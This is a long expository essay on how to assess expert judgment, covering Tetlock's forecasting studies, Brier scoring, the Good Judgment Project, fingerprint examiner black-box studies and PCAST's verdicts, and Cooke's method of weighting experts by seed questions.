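It is easier to guess where a person's skill ends than where a model's does. An employer can ask the auditor how many frauds she has investigated and how she found out whether she was right. Practice doesn't always produce skill, as the blackjack dealers show, but someone who hasn't practised a task usually lacks the skill. The equivalent for a model would be what it learned in training, which most users can't inspect. Even if they could, tasks that look alike to people may not be alike for the model. Gans notes that small changes in phrasing, formatting or the length of the accompanying text can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and that these effects are hard to predict. His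 analysis also implies that users are slow to learn where a model is reliable if tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes abruptly between neighbouring tasks.

A model is easier to rate than a person in one respect, because its many users can pool their results and still be rating a single judge, at least until the developer changes it. But they need to test it on a wider range of cases than they would a person. If the auditor judges 40 invoices correctly, her employer can be fairly confident that she won't fail on the next one because somebody worded the request differently. A model might, so its 40 test cases should vary in wording, length and format as much as the real ones will.

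## Long-range political forecasting as a test case

Kahneman and Klein were most pessimistic about political forecasting, and their evidence came mainly from one long study. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began it in the 1980s, after serving as the most junior member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed that many of the famous specialists on the committee completely contradicted one another and weren't moved by counterarguments. He decided to track how accurate experts' forecasts were. Over about twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years of experience in their fields, and he published the results in 2005.

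Most questions offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

This format probably explains why published accounts give different sizes for the study. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock, writing in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, give about 28,000 predictions. A three-way question produces three estimates but only one prediction, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. That isn't an exact match, and Tetlock has elsewhere said about 29,000, but the two counts clearly describe the same data.

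Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several others. One set gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, equivalent to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The others came from Berkeley undergraduates, experts forecasting outside their own field, simple rules such as predicting that the recent past would continue, and statistical models that forecast a variable from its own history and that of related variables.

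### The Brier score

To compare forecasters who state probabilities, researchers need a way of scoring them that doesn't just count right and wrong answers. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one event it is

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

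Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Her expected score would be worse if she exaggerated and said 100% (0.30) or hedged and said 50% (0.25).

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a formula that splits the average score into three parts. The researcher first groups the forecasts by stated probability. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all at probability *f*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of its events happen, while a share *o* of all the events happen, then

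Brier score = Σ*n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*N* − Σ*n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²/*N* + *o*(1 − *o*)

- **Calibration error**, the first term, is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.
- **Discrimination**, the second term, measures how well the forecaster has separated events that are likely from events that aren't. It lowers the score, so more is better. Tetlock and colleagues call it resolution.
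- **Uncertainty**, the last term, depends only on the base rate *o* and not on the forecaster. It is largest when half of the events happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 30 of them happen. She gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 10 happen. The base rate across all 100 events is 40%.

| | Events she put at 80% | Events she put at 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that happened | 60% | 20% | 40% |
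| Calibration error | (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 | (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination | (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 | (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so her score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Someone who said 40% every time would have no calibration error and no discrimination, and would score 0.24. She does slightly better, but she loses half of her gain from discrimination because she is too sure of the likelier events. If she had said 60% instead of 80%, she would have scored 0.20.

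If the events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, anyone with her record can correct her calibration by reading her "80%" as 60%. This correction can't improve her discrimination, because that requires knowing something about the individual events. The distinction matters for judging an environment because, where outcomes are unpredictable, a forecaster can still be perfectly calibrated by stating the base rate but can discriminate only by luck.

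### How the chimp competes

The chimp is harder to beat on three-way questions than it sounds. It gives each outcome a 33% probability, and exactly one of the three happens each time, so a third of the outcomes it forecasts come true. It is therefore perfectly calibrated without any knowledge, and its Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is always 0.22.

Now suppose an expert can pick the right outcome 60% of the time, almost twice as often as the chimp. Her score depends on how sure she claims to be:

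| Probability she gives her favourite | Probability she gives each of the others | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.19 |

If the expert is certain every time, she scores worse than the chimp, even though she knows much more. So a poor Brier score can mean either that an expert knows little or that overconfidence has hidden what she knows.

Tetlock's experts were overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton that events they thought 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. According to a review on Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not.

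### What the experts could and couldn't do

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing. Gardner and Tetlock add that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past. More elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Experts forecasting in their own field were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and years of experience made no difference.

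The Berkeley psychology majors did far worse than both the experts and the chimp. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, that Tetlock made too little of this result, since it was his only major comparison of experts with laypeople.

Tetlock and colleagues state plainly that the study did not show that experts' forecasts were no better than a chimp's, but popular accounts of the findings are much harsher. Lehrer wrote that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. The World Bank blog post *(Not) predicting the future* repeats the critic Louis Menand's summary that experts are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". According to Tetlock, the politician Michael Gove relied on the study during the Brexit debate to question the experts who opposed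 leaving the European Union.

The popular version is closer to the truth for distant events. Neward's notes on Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* record that experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance on longer-range ones. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance five years ahead, and that those who do don't beat simple extrapolation.

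### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking best predicted their accuracy. Tetlock described them as hedgehogs or foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs apply one grand idea everywhere, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, so they can be on the left or the right. Foxes draw on many sources, distrust grand ideas and more readily see the case for other outcomes. They had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs.

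Foxes also learned more from surprises. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory of Soviet politics, and some event has a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if a rival theory is right. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 44%, by the rules of probability. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the way to the prescribed confidence and hedgehogs about 19%, which would leave a typical fox at about 55% and a typical hedgehog at about 65%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

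The experts made excuses for their mistakes. Some said that their prediction had nearly come true, though almost nobody accepted this excuse from rivals. Others said that they had made the right mistake, because it was better to err on the side of caution. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had. Experts who explain away or misremember their mistakes learn little from feedback, however clear it is. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for some of the excuses, but a gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained.

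Foxes were more prone than other experts to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into many scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Probabilities for a full set of scenarios should add up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. Foxes could imagine so many plausible stories that they gave each one too much probability. When they scaled their answers back to a total of 1, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs.

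Hedgehogs forecast better as a group than individually, because their extreme errors partly cancel out. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average. But television programmes rarely present an average of their guests' forecasts. In the new edition of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2017) describes an inverse relation between the signs of good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits. Well-known pundits are therefore a poor sample for judging what forecasters can do.

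### Does failure show that the task is impossible?

Kahneman and Klein take Tetlock's results as evidence about politics itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Tetlock's experts were highly educated and experienced.
2. They were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term political forecasts.
3. They failed consistently.
4. If the environment contained regularities that people could learn, such experts would have learned some and outperformed the novices.
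5. So the problem lies in the environment. Large historical developments are too complex to forecast, and the task is impossible.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth step, which they leave unstated. They also imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, they argue, but nobody can know how.

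The comparison with newspaper readers is imprecise. The experts easily beat the undergraduates, who were the closest in the study to untrained forecasters. The people specialists failed to beat were mostly experts in other fields, who were highly educated and followed the news. This suggests that knowledge helped, but that specialised knowledge added little to good general knowledge.

The success of the statistical models is a bigger problem for the argument. A model can beat chance only if the past contains some information about the future, so at least some of Tetlock's questions were predictable, and the experts used the regularities less well than a formula did. Kahneman and Klein report the same pattern for clinical psychologists without concluding that diagnosis is impossible. The foxes' better discrimination also suggests that some outcomes were predictable, though these results combine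 short and long horizons, which makes them weaker evidence about five-year forecasts.

Kahneman and Klein argue that skill requires prompt feedback as well as a regular environment, and five-year forecasts don't provide that feedback. So even if the experts had failed completely, their failure alone wouldn't show whether the environment has no regularities or the experts never had the chance to learn them.

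The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study had no public winners or losers, because Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity. Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Typical performance under these conditions is weak evidence about the best that anyone could do.

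The thought experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Kahneman and Klein draw from it. It gives good reason to think that nobody in 1900 could have foreseen particular dictators and their wars, but it has no bearing on whether someone in 1997 could tell which countries were likely to build nuclear weapons by 2022.

### How hard were the questions?

Caplan objects to how Tetlock chose his questions. Tetlock left out ones that experts would consider dumb, so Caplan argues in Econlib (2005) that the study covers only matters on which experts haven't reached a consensus. He accepts that experts are overconfident about these matters, but says this doesn't show they are overconfident about their core findings. He later summed up the questions as too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, which stand for random guessing. Tetlock also made random guessing more accurate by dividing the answers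 into sensible ranges, since without them a random guess might be growth of a million per cent.

The mix of questions can greatly change an expert's advantage over chance, and there is no natural mix to choose. Suppose an expert scores 0.20 on hard three-way questions, barely better than the chimp's 0.22. If half of the questions were so easy that she put 98% on the right answer, her average would fall to about 0.10, while the chimp would still score 0.22.

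Caplan's point is much weaker when the experts are compared with the simple rules. A rule that predicts no change would also do very well on easy questions, so adding such questions would not show that experts know more than the rule does. Collins similarly thinks that Tetlock was hard on the experts, but that extrapolation is the right standard and the experts did badly against it.

### Better forecasters on shorter questions

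In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a forecasting tournament among five research teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%, so forecasters couldn't succeed just by recognising the obvious.

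The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the competition. Its volunteers could update their forecasts as events unfolded, and an algorithm combined them. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%, and were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. The 86.2% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes days close to the deadline, when the answer to many questions was nearly certain.

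The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so its evidence about how to improve forecasts is fairly strong. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets. An algorithm that combined forecasts and moved the result closer to 0 or 1 added another 35% over a simple average. Moving the result this way can help when forecasters know different things, because several people who each have a separate reason to say 70% should together be surer than 70%.

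Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters in elite teams of "superforecasters". Their performance did not fall back toward the average the next year, and their calibration and discrimination improved. Some experts had told Tetlock to expect disappointment, because if accuracy were mostly luck, the best forecasters of one year would do little better than average the next.

Some of the superforecasters' improvement may have come from their new title or teammates rather than the ability that got them selected. Tetlock and colleagues say they had not yet tested how ordinary forecasters would do with the title, or superforecasters without it. Either explanation still requires the questions to be predictable, because no title or team would help people forecast pure chance.

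According to Tetlock's class at Edge, the superforecasters were also as good at distinguishing likely from unlikely events about 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were at 80 days. An event that most people can't predict a year ahead may therefore still be predictable.

The tournament is only limited evidence about Kahneman and Klein's claim, because their claim was about long-range forecasts. Its questions covered events not much more than 400 days away, and Tetlock was pessimistic about forecasting five years ahead. But the results do undermine their reason for the claim. The failure of typical experts did not show the limit of what people could forecast one year ahead, so it can't show the limit at five years.

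### Forecasts 25 years ahead

A small side project of Tetlock's original study tested long-range forecasting directly. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of the 25-year questions could be scored in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession.

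Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists and generalists with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other always states the base rate for the period in question, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is a demanding rival. The Brier scores were:

| Question and horizon | Base rate | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
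| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These scores are much lower than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, mostly because the events were rare, so the base-rate rule in the same row is a better comparison. On nuclear weapons, specialists' error was roughly half the rule's, even at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth lower at 25 years, and specialists did no better than generalists.

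The nuclear specialists were better than the generalists at telling which declarations would happen, and weren't simply raising the alarm more often. Of their forecasts above 50%, 23% were false alarms, compared with 45% for the generalists. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might account for most of this skill. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it think its existence is threatened? Could alliances reassure it? Could sanctions or aid persuade it to stop? They haven't tested a rule based on these questions, but equally simple formulas have done well in other fields.

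The result for nuclear weapons rests on very few events. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The specialists made hundreds of forecasts, but these were not independent of one another. If specialists in the 1990s shared the view that South Asia and North Korea were the main proliferation risks, that view could account for most of their advantage. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they deliberately chose slowly changing matters that forecasters had some chance of predicting, and that participants spent only about a minute on each country.

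So the study can't show how much of world politics is predictable 25 years ahead, but it is a counterexample to the claim that long-range political forecasting must fail. It is also consistent with Tetlock's pessimism about five-year forecasts, which came from tournaments that covered topics such as changes of leader and economic growth. Countries usually need years to build a nuclear weapon, while a government can fall in a week. How far ahead people can forecast something depends on how fast it changes, so "long-range political forecasts" is too broad a category to have a single validity.

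### Events that happen once or never

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave an average chance of 5% for the next ten years, and generalists gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, 0.85 against 0.73 on the 10-year and 25-year forecasts combined.

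Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that history runs only once, so if a catastrophe has never happened, nobody can tell whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. Scoring works for growth rates and elections because forecasters make many such predictions and their luck averages out. A forecaster's record on common events can show that she is generally careful with probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

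Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score instead for such cases. It is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. Someone who gives 1% to an event that happens scores 4.6, twice the penalty for someone who gave it 10%. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but it doesn't make the true risk any easier to determine.

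### AI forecasters

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that very simple machine models could often outperform people, partly because people expect too much change in the short term. He also said that new tournaments were combining human judgment with AI. Language models have since begun making forecasts on their own. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models and people the same questions before anyone knows the answers, and the forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems.

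When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters were more accurate than the best models. AI has improved so quickly since then that this result is a poor guide to which is ahead in late 2026.

Neither comparison can yet cover the time horizons at which human experts struggled most. A five-year forecast made in 2024 can't be scored until 2029. Researchers could instead test a model on the past, for example by asking it to forecast, as if in 1997, which countries would go nuclear. But its training data probably covers the 1998 Indian and Pakistani tests, so a good score might reflect memory rather than foresight. Training a model only on text written before 1997 would avoid this problem, as long as no later text slipped in.

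## Ways to test a judge

The specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1997 had poor conditions for learning, because nobody gets prompt feedback on a 25-year forecast. They turned out to have some skill anyway, but it took until 2022 to find out. Whether someone could have learned a skill is a separate question from whether anyone can find out if they have it. The two often go together, since the feedback that teaches a judge also lets other people keep score, but all four combinations occur:

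| | Others can test the skill | Others can hardly test the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge could have learned it** | A chess player, who meets recurring patterns and has a rating that comes from wins and losses | A fire commander, who has seen many fires but whose choices nobody can rerun |
| **The judge could hardly have learned it** | Someone who picks shares using public information, and whose returns are known within a year | Someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear war in the next century |

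Fingerprint examiners don't fit into one cell. They compare a latent print, which someone left unintentionally at a crime scene, with prints from a known person and decide whether the same finger made both. In casework they rarely learn whether they were right. A conviction doesn't confirm the match, because the examiner's testimony may have helped to produce it. But researchers can test examiners with prints from known fingers, even where nobody can check an examiner's decision in a particular case.

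### Inferring skill from the environment

Kahneman and Klein recommend testing a judge by considering whether the environment is regular enough to learn and whether the judge has had the chance to learn it. This test is easy to apply, requires no scores, and is sometimes the only option for a decision that won't be repeated. But it is indirect, and it can lead people to trust a poor judge or distrust a good one.

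Baseball scouts and the therapists at the American counselling centre had plenty of opportunity to learn but didn't use it well. Fingerprint examiners have less opportunity to learn from casework, yet they rarely match prints from different fingers when researchers test them. In its 2016 review of forensic methods, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that examiners can't readily learn from their mistakes in casework because they don't know which decisions were mistakes. Judging examiners by that alone would underestimate their skill. They presumably learned mostly in training, where an instructor can know the source of every print.

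The method also can't distinguish between two people with the same history, although Kahneman and Klein say that talent surely matters. And it depends partly on scores. Kahneman and Klein note that the result of Tetlock's study wasn't obvious when he began it, so for long-range politics somebody had to spend years scoring judges before anyone could rate the environment.

### Scoring a track record

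The most direct test is to compare a judge's past decisions with what happened, using the Brier score if the judge stated probabilities. This tests the judge on real cases, with real pressures and stakes. But it works only if the outcomes become known for both right and wrong decisions.

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the FBI made one error in every 11 million cases. The agency had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST points out, this assumes that every error had been discovered. Sometimes a new technique can show whether past judgments were right. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had compared under a microscope in real cases. Of 80 pairs that had looked indistinguishable, nine (11%) came from different people.

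Track records also take a long time to build up. Suppose an adviser makes yes-or-no predictions that a coin would get right half the time, and claims to be right 60% of the time. Her client wants a test that a coin-flipper would pass only 5% of the time and that she would pass 80% of the time if her claim is true. The number of scored predictions needed is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

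The 1.645 comes from the 5% requirement and the 0.842 from the 80% requirement. The adviser passes if she gets about 87 of the 153 right. At ten predictions a year, that takes about 15 years, and it takes much longer if her advantage is smaller:

| True accuracy | Scored predictions needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 37 | 4 |
| 60% | 153 | 15 |
| 55% | 617 | 62 |

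Even then, she has a one in five chance of failing if she is as good as she says. If the client runs the same test on 20 advisers who are all guessing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Her skill or the environment may also change over 15 years.

The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. Ten predictions about the same recession provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events, because one piece of luck can determine most of the results.

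The delay depends on how quickly decisions arrive and get resolved. A fingerprint examiner can compare 153 pairs of known prints in a few weeks.

### Test cases with known answers

Courts had relied on fingerprints for more than a century before *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test of this kind. The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, in which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of over 58 million people for prints that looked similar.

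For each pair, the examiner first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use. If it was, the examiner compared the two prints and answered that they came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison was inconclusive. The main results cover latent prints that the examiner considered good enough for an identification:

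- Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1%. Five examiners made them.
- They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did this at least once.

Before the test, 65% of the participants said they weren't aware of having made a wrong exclusion since their training. Whether they were aware of one had no relation to how many they made in the test. Length of experience had no significant relation to accuracy either. That is what one would expect if examiners learn from known prints in training and then get little feedback, though such an experienced group may also have included too few beginners to show an improvement.

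PCAST thought tests like this were indispensable. It distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its purpose. It has validity as applied if the particular examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. For methods that rely on human judgment, PCAST wanted foundational validity to rest on "black-box studies", which test many examiners and measure how often they get the right answer, without looking into how they reach it. The test samples have to resemble casework, nobody in contact with the examiners may know the answers, and the organisers should have no stake in the result. More than one group must find similar results.

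PCAST's verdicts on methods that depend on examiners' judgment were:

| Method | Evidence in 2016 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Two studies; false identifications could be as frequent as 1 in 306 or 1 in 18 | Valid, but with a substantial error rate |
| Matching ammunition to a particular gun | One suitable study; false matches 1 in 66, possibly 1 in 46 | Not yet established |
| Matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe | No suitable study | Not established |
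| Bitemarks | No suitable study; false matches typically above 10% in the few that exist | Far from valid, with poor prospects |

The figure of 1 in 306 is an upper limit that PCAST calculated from the study by Ulery and colleagues. The study found six errors in 4,083 comparisons, or 1 in 681. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the rate to 1 in 604. If the true rate were higher than 1 in 306, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper limit.

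Several forensic organisations objected that experience, training and professional standards could also establish that a method is valid. PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had identified another way of measuring how often examiners are right. One group compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas US law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. That is a good answer for courts, but it implies that the standard of proof depends on what people will do with the judgment. A fire commander, for example, has to act without waiting for a black-box study.

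### How test cases mislead

Experts can make far fewer errors in an artificial test than at work if the test contains hints. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options, so an examiner could pick the closest match even if it would not have been close enough in a real case. According to PCAST, studies with this design underestimated the rate of false matches by a factor of more than 100.

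A test can also be too easy. The president of the leading American company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories has said publicly that the community favours easy ones. People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The US Transportation Security Administration avoids this by sending luggage with hidden weapons through its own checkpoints. Some forensic laboratories have begun to slip test samples into ordinary casework, but this is hard to arrange where the evidence consists of physical objects with paperwork attached. The participants in Ulery and colleagues' study knew they were taking part in one, and most were volunteers, who may be better than the average examiner.

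The share of identifications that are correct depends on the mix of cases, even if the examiners perform exactly as they did in the test. In the study, 59% of the comparisons involved prints from the same finger, and 99.8% of the identifications were correct. The examiners identified about 62% of the same-finger pairs as matches, and about 0.15% of the different-finger pairs. Suppose a police force searches a large database and only one comparison in 100 involves prints from the same finger. In 10,000 comparisons, the examiners would make about 62 correct identifications and 15 false ones, so about one identification in five would be wrong. There would be fewer false identifications if the different-finger pairs were easier than those in the study.

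A study of many examiners also gives little information about any one of them. Each examiner compared an average of 33 pairs of prints from different fingers. If someone makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 9% for 33 cases. An examiner would need about 1,800 comparisons without a false identification to show a rate below 1 in 600. Ulery and colleagues therefore described individual rates of false identification as too low to measure precisely.

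Hicklin and colleagues repeated the study with 156 examiners and a newer, larger FBI database in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). Examiners falsely identified 0.2% of the different-finger pairs, but one participant made most of those errors, so the average was too high for nearly everyone and much too low for that person. The researchers had worried that the larger database would turn up more prints that look deceptively alike, but they found no evidence that it increased false identifications.

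Not everyone finished the test. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 14,224 responses, but 156 people judging 100 pairs each would have produced 15,600. If the missing 9% were harder than the rest, the published error rates are too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* offers ways to account for missing responses, but any such model must make assumptions about them.

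### How to count "inconclusive"

Even with a known answer for every pair, the error rate depends on what to do with inconclusive responses. The 2025 study shows how much. When two prints came from the same finger, 62.6% of responses were identifications, 4.2% were wrong exclusions and 17.5% were inconclusive. When they came from different fingers, 0.2% were false identifications, 69.8% were exclusions and 12.9% were inconclusive. In the remaining responses, the examiner considered the latent print unusable and made no comparison. There are at least three ways to turn these figures into error rates:

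| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors on different fingers | Errors on the same finger |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as answers that aren't errors | 0.2% | 5% |
| Leave them out | 0.3% | 6% |
| Count them as errors | 16% | 26% |

PCAST leaves inconclusive results out of error rates because evidence against a defendant is normally a definite conclusion. Its extreme example is a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, ten false matches and no correct results in 1,000 tests. Counting all the tests gives an error rate of 1%, but every match that reached a court would be wrong.

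Leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate creates a different problem, since examiners can improve their scores by being more cautious in the test than in casework. Suppose a fingerprint examiner compares 200 pairs of prints from different fingers, 40 of which are difficult. In casework she would give a definite answer on every pair and wrongly match four of the difficult ones, an error rate of 2%. In the test she calls all 40 difficult pairs inconclusive and makes no errors on the other 160. Her measured error rate would then be zero, but it would leave out the difficult pairs, where she makes her errors in casework.

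Counting every inconclusive answer as an error would be unfair to examiners, because some prints are too smudged to decide. Whether two prints came from the same finger has a true answer, but Ulery and colleagues explain that there is no absolute standard for whether a print contains enough information to reach a conclusion. The best guide is what other examiners decide, and they often disagree. In the 2011 study, some examiners reached a conclusion on only 7% of the different-finger pairs they were given and others on 96%. Some of that range is due to chance, because each examiner saw different pairs.

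An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* reports that firearms examiners in some regions give inconclusive answers notably more often when the items come from different sources. In those regions, "inconclusive" slightly favours the defendant, though a jury would probably take it as neutral. In the 2025 fingerprint study, it counted against the defendant, because inconclusive answers were about 1.4 times as common for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers.

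Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, propose separating method conformance (whether the analyst followed the procedure) from method performance (how well the procedure distinguishes same-source pairs from other pairs). An inconclusive answer can then be correct under the procedure without counting as a success or a failure at telling fingers apart. Lund told Forensic Magazine, in *How to Handle Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates*, that error rates are suitable only if all cases seem equally hard and the expert has to answer yes or no.

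He has a strong case, because you can calculate any rate in the table from the full set of responses but can't recover the responses from a single rate. A court still has to interpret the responses, though, and an employer comparing two examiners has to decide how much a missed match matters relative to a false one. Ulery and colleagues say this weighting could depend on policy.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

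Some questions have no answer yet, such as how much water will leak through an ageing dam in a flood larger than any on record, and no one can construct test cases that closely resemble them. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for combining experts' answers to such questions and described it in a 1991 book. The analyst asks the experts the real questions along with seed questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon know them, but the experts don't. The analyst then gives the most weight on the real questions to the experts who did best on the seed questions.

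For every question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With *N* seed questions, if *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

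2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance. The table shows some examples for 20 seed questions:

| Expert | True values in each of the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
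| Very overconfident | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 |

The very overconfident expert was surprised nine times, when she should have been surprised about twice. An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

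Calibration matters far more than information in practice. If the slightly overconfident expert has an information score of 1 and the very overconfident one has a score of 3, because her ranges are much narrower, the products of their calibration and information scores are 0.62 and about 0.003. The slightly overconfident expert therefore gets more than 99% of the weight.

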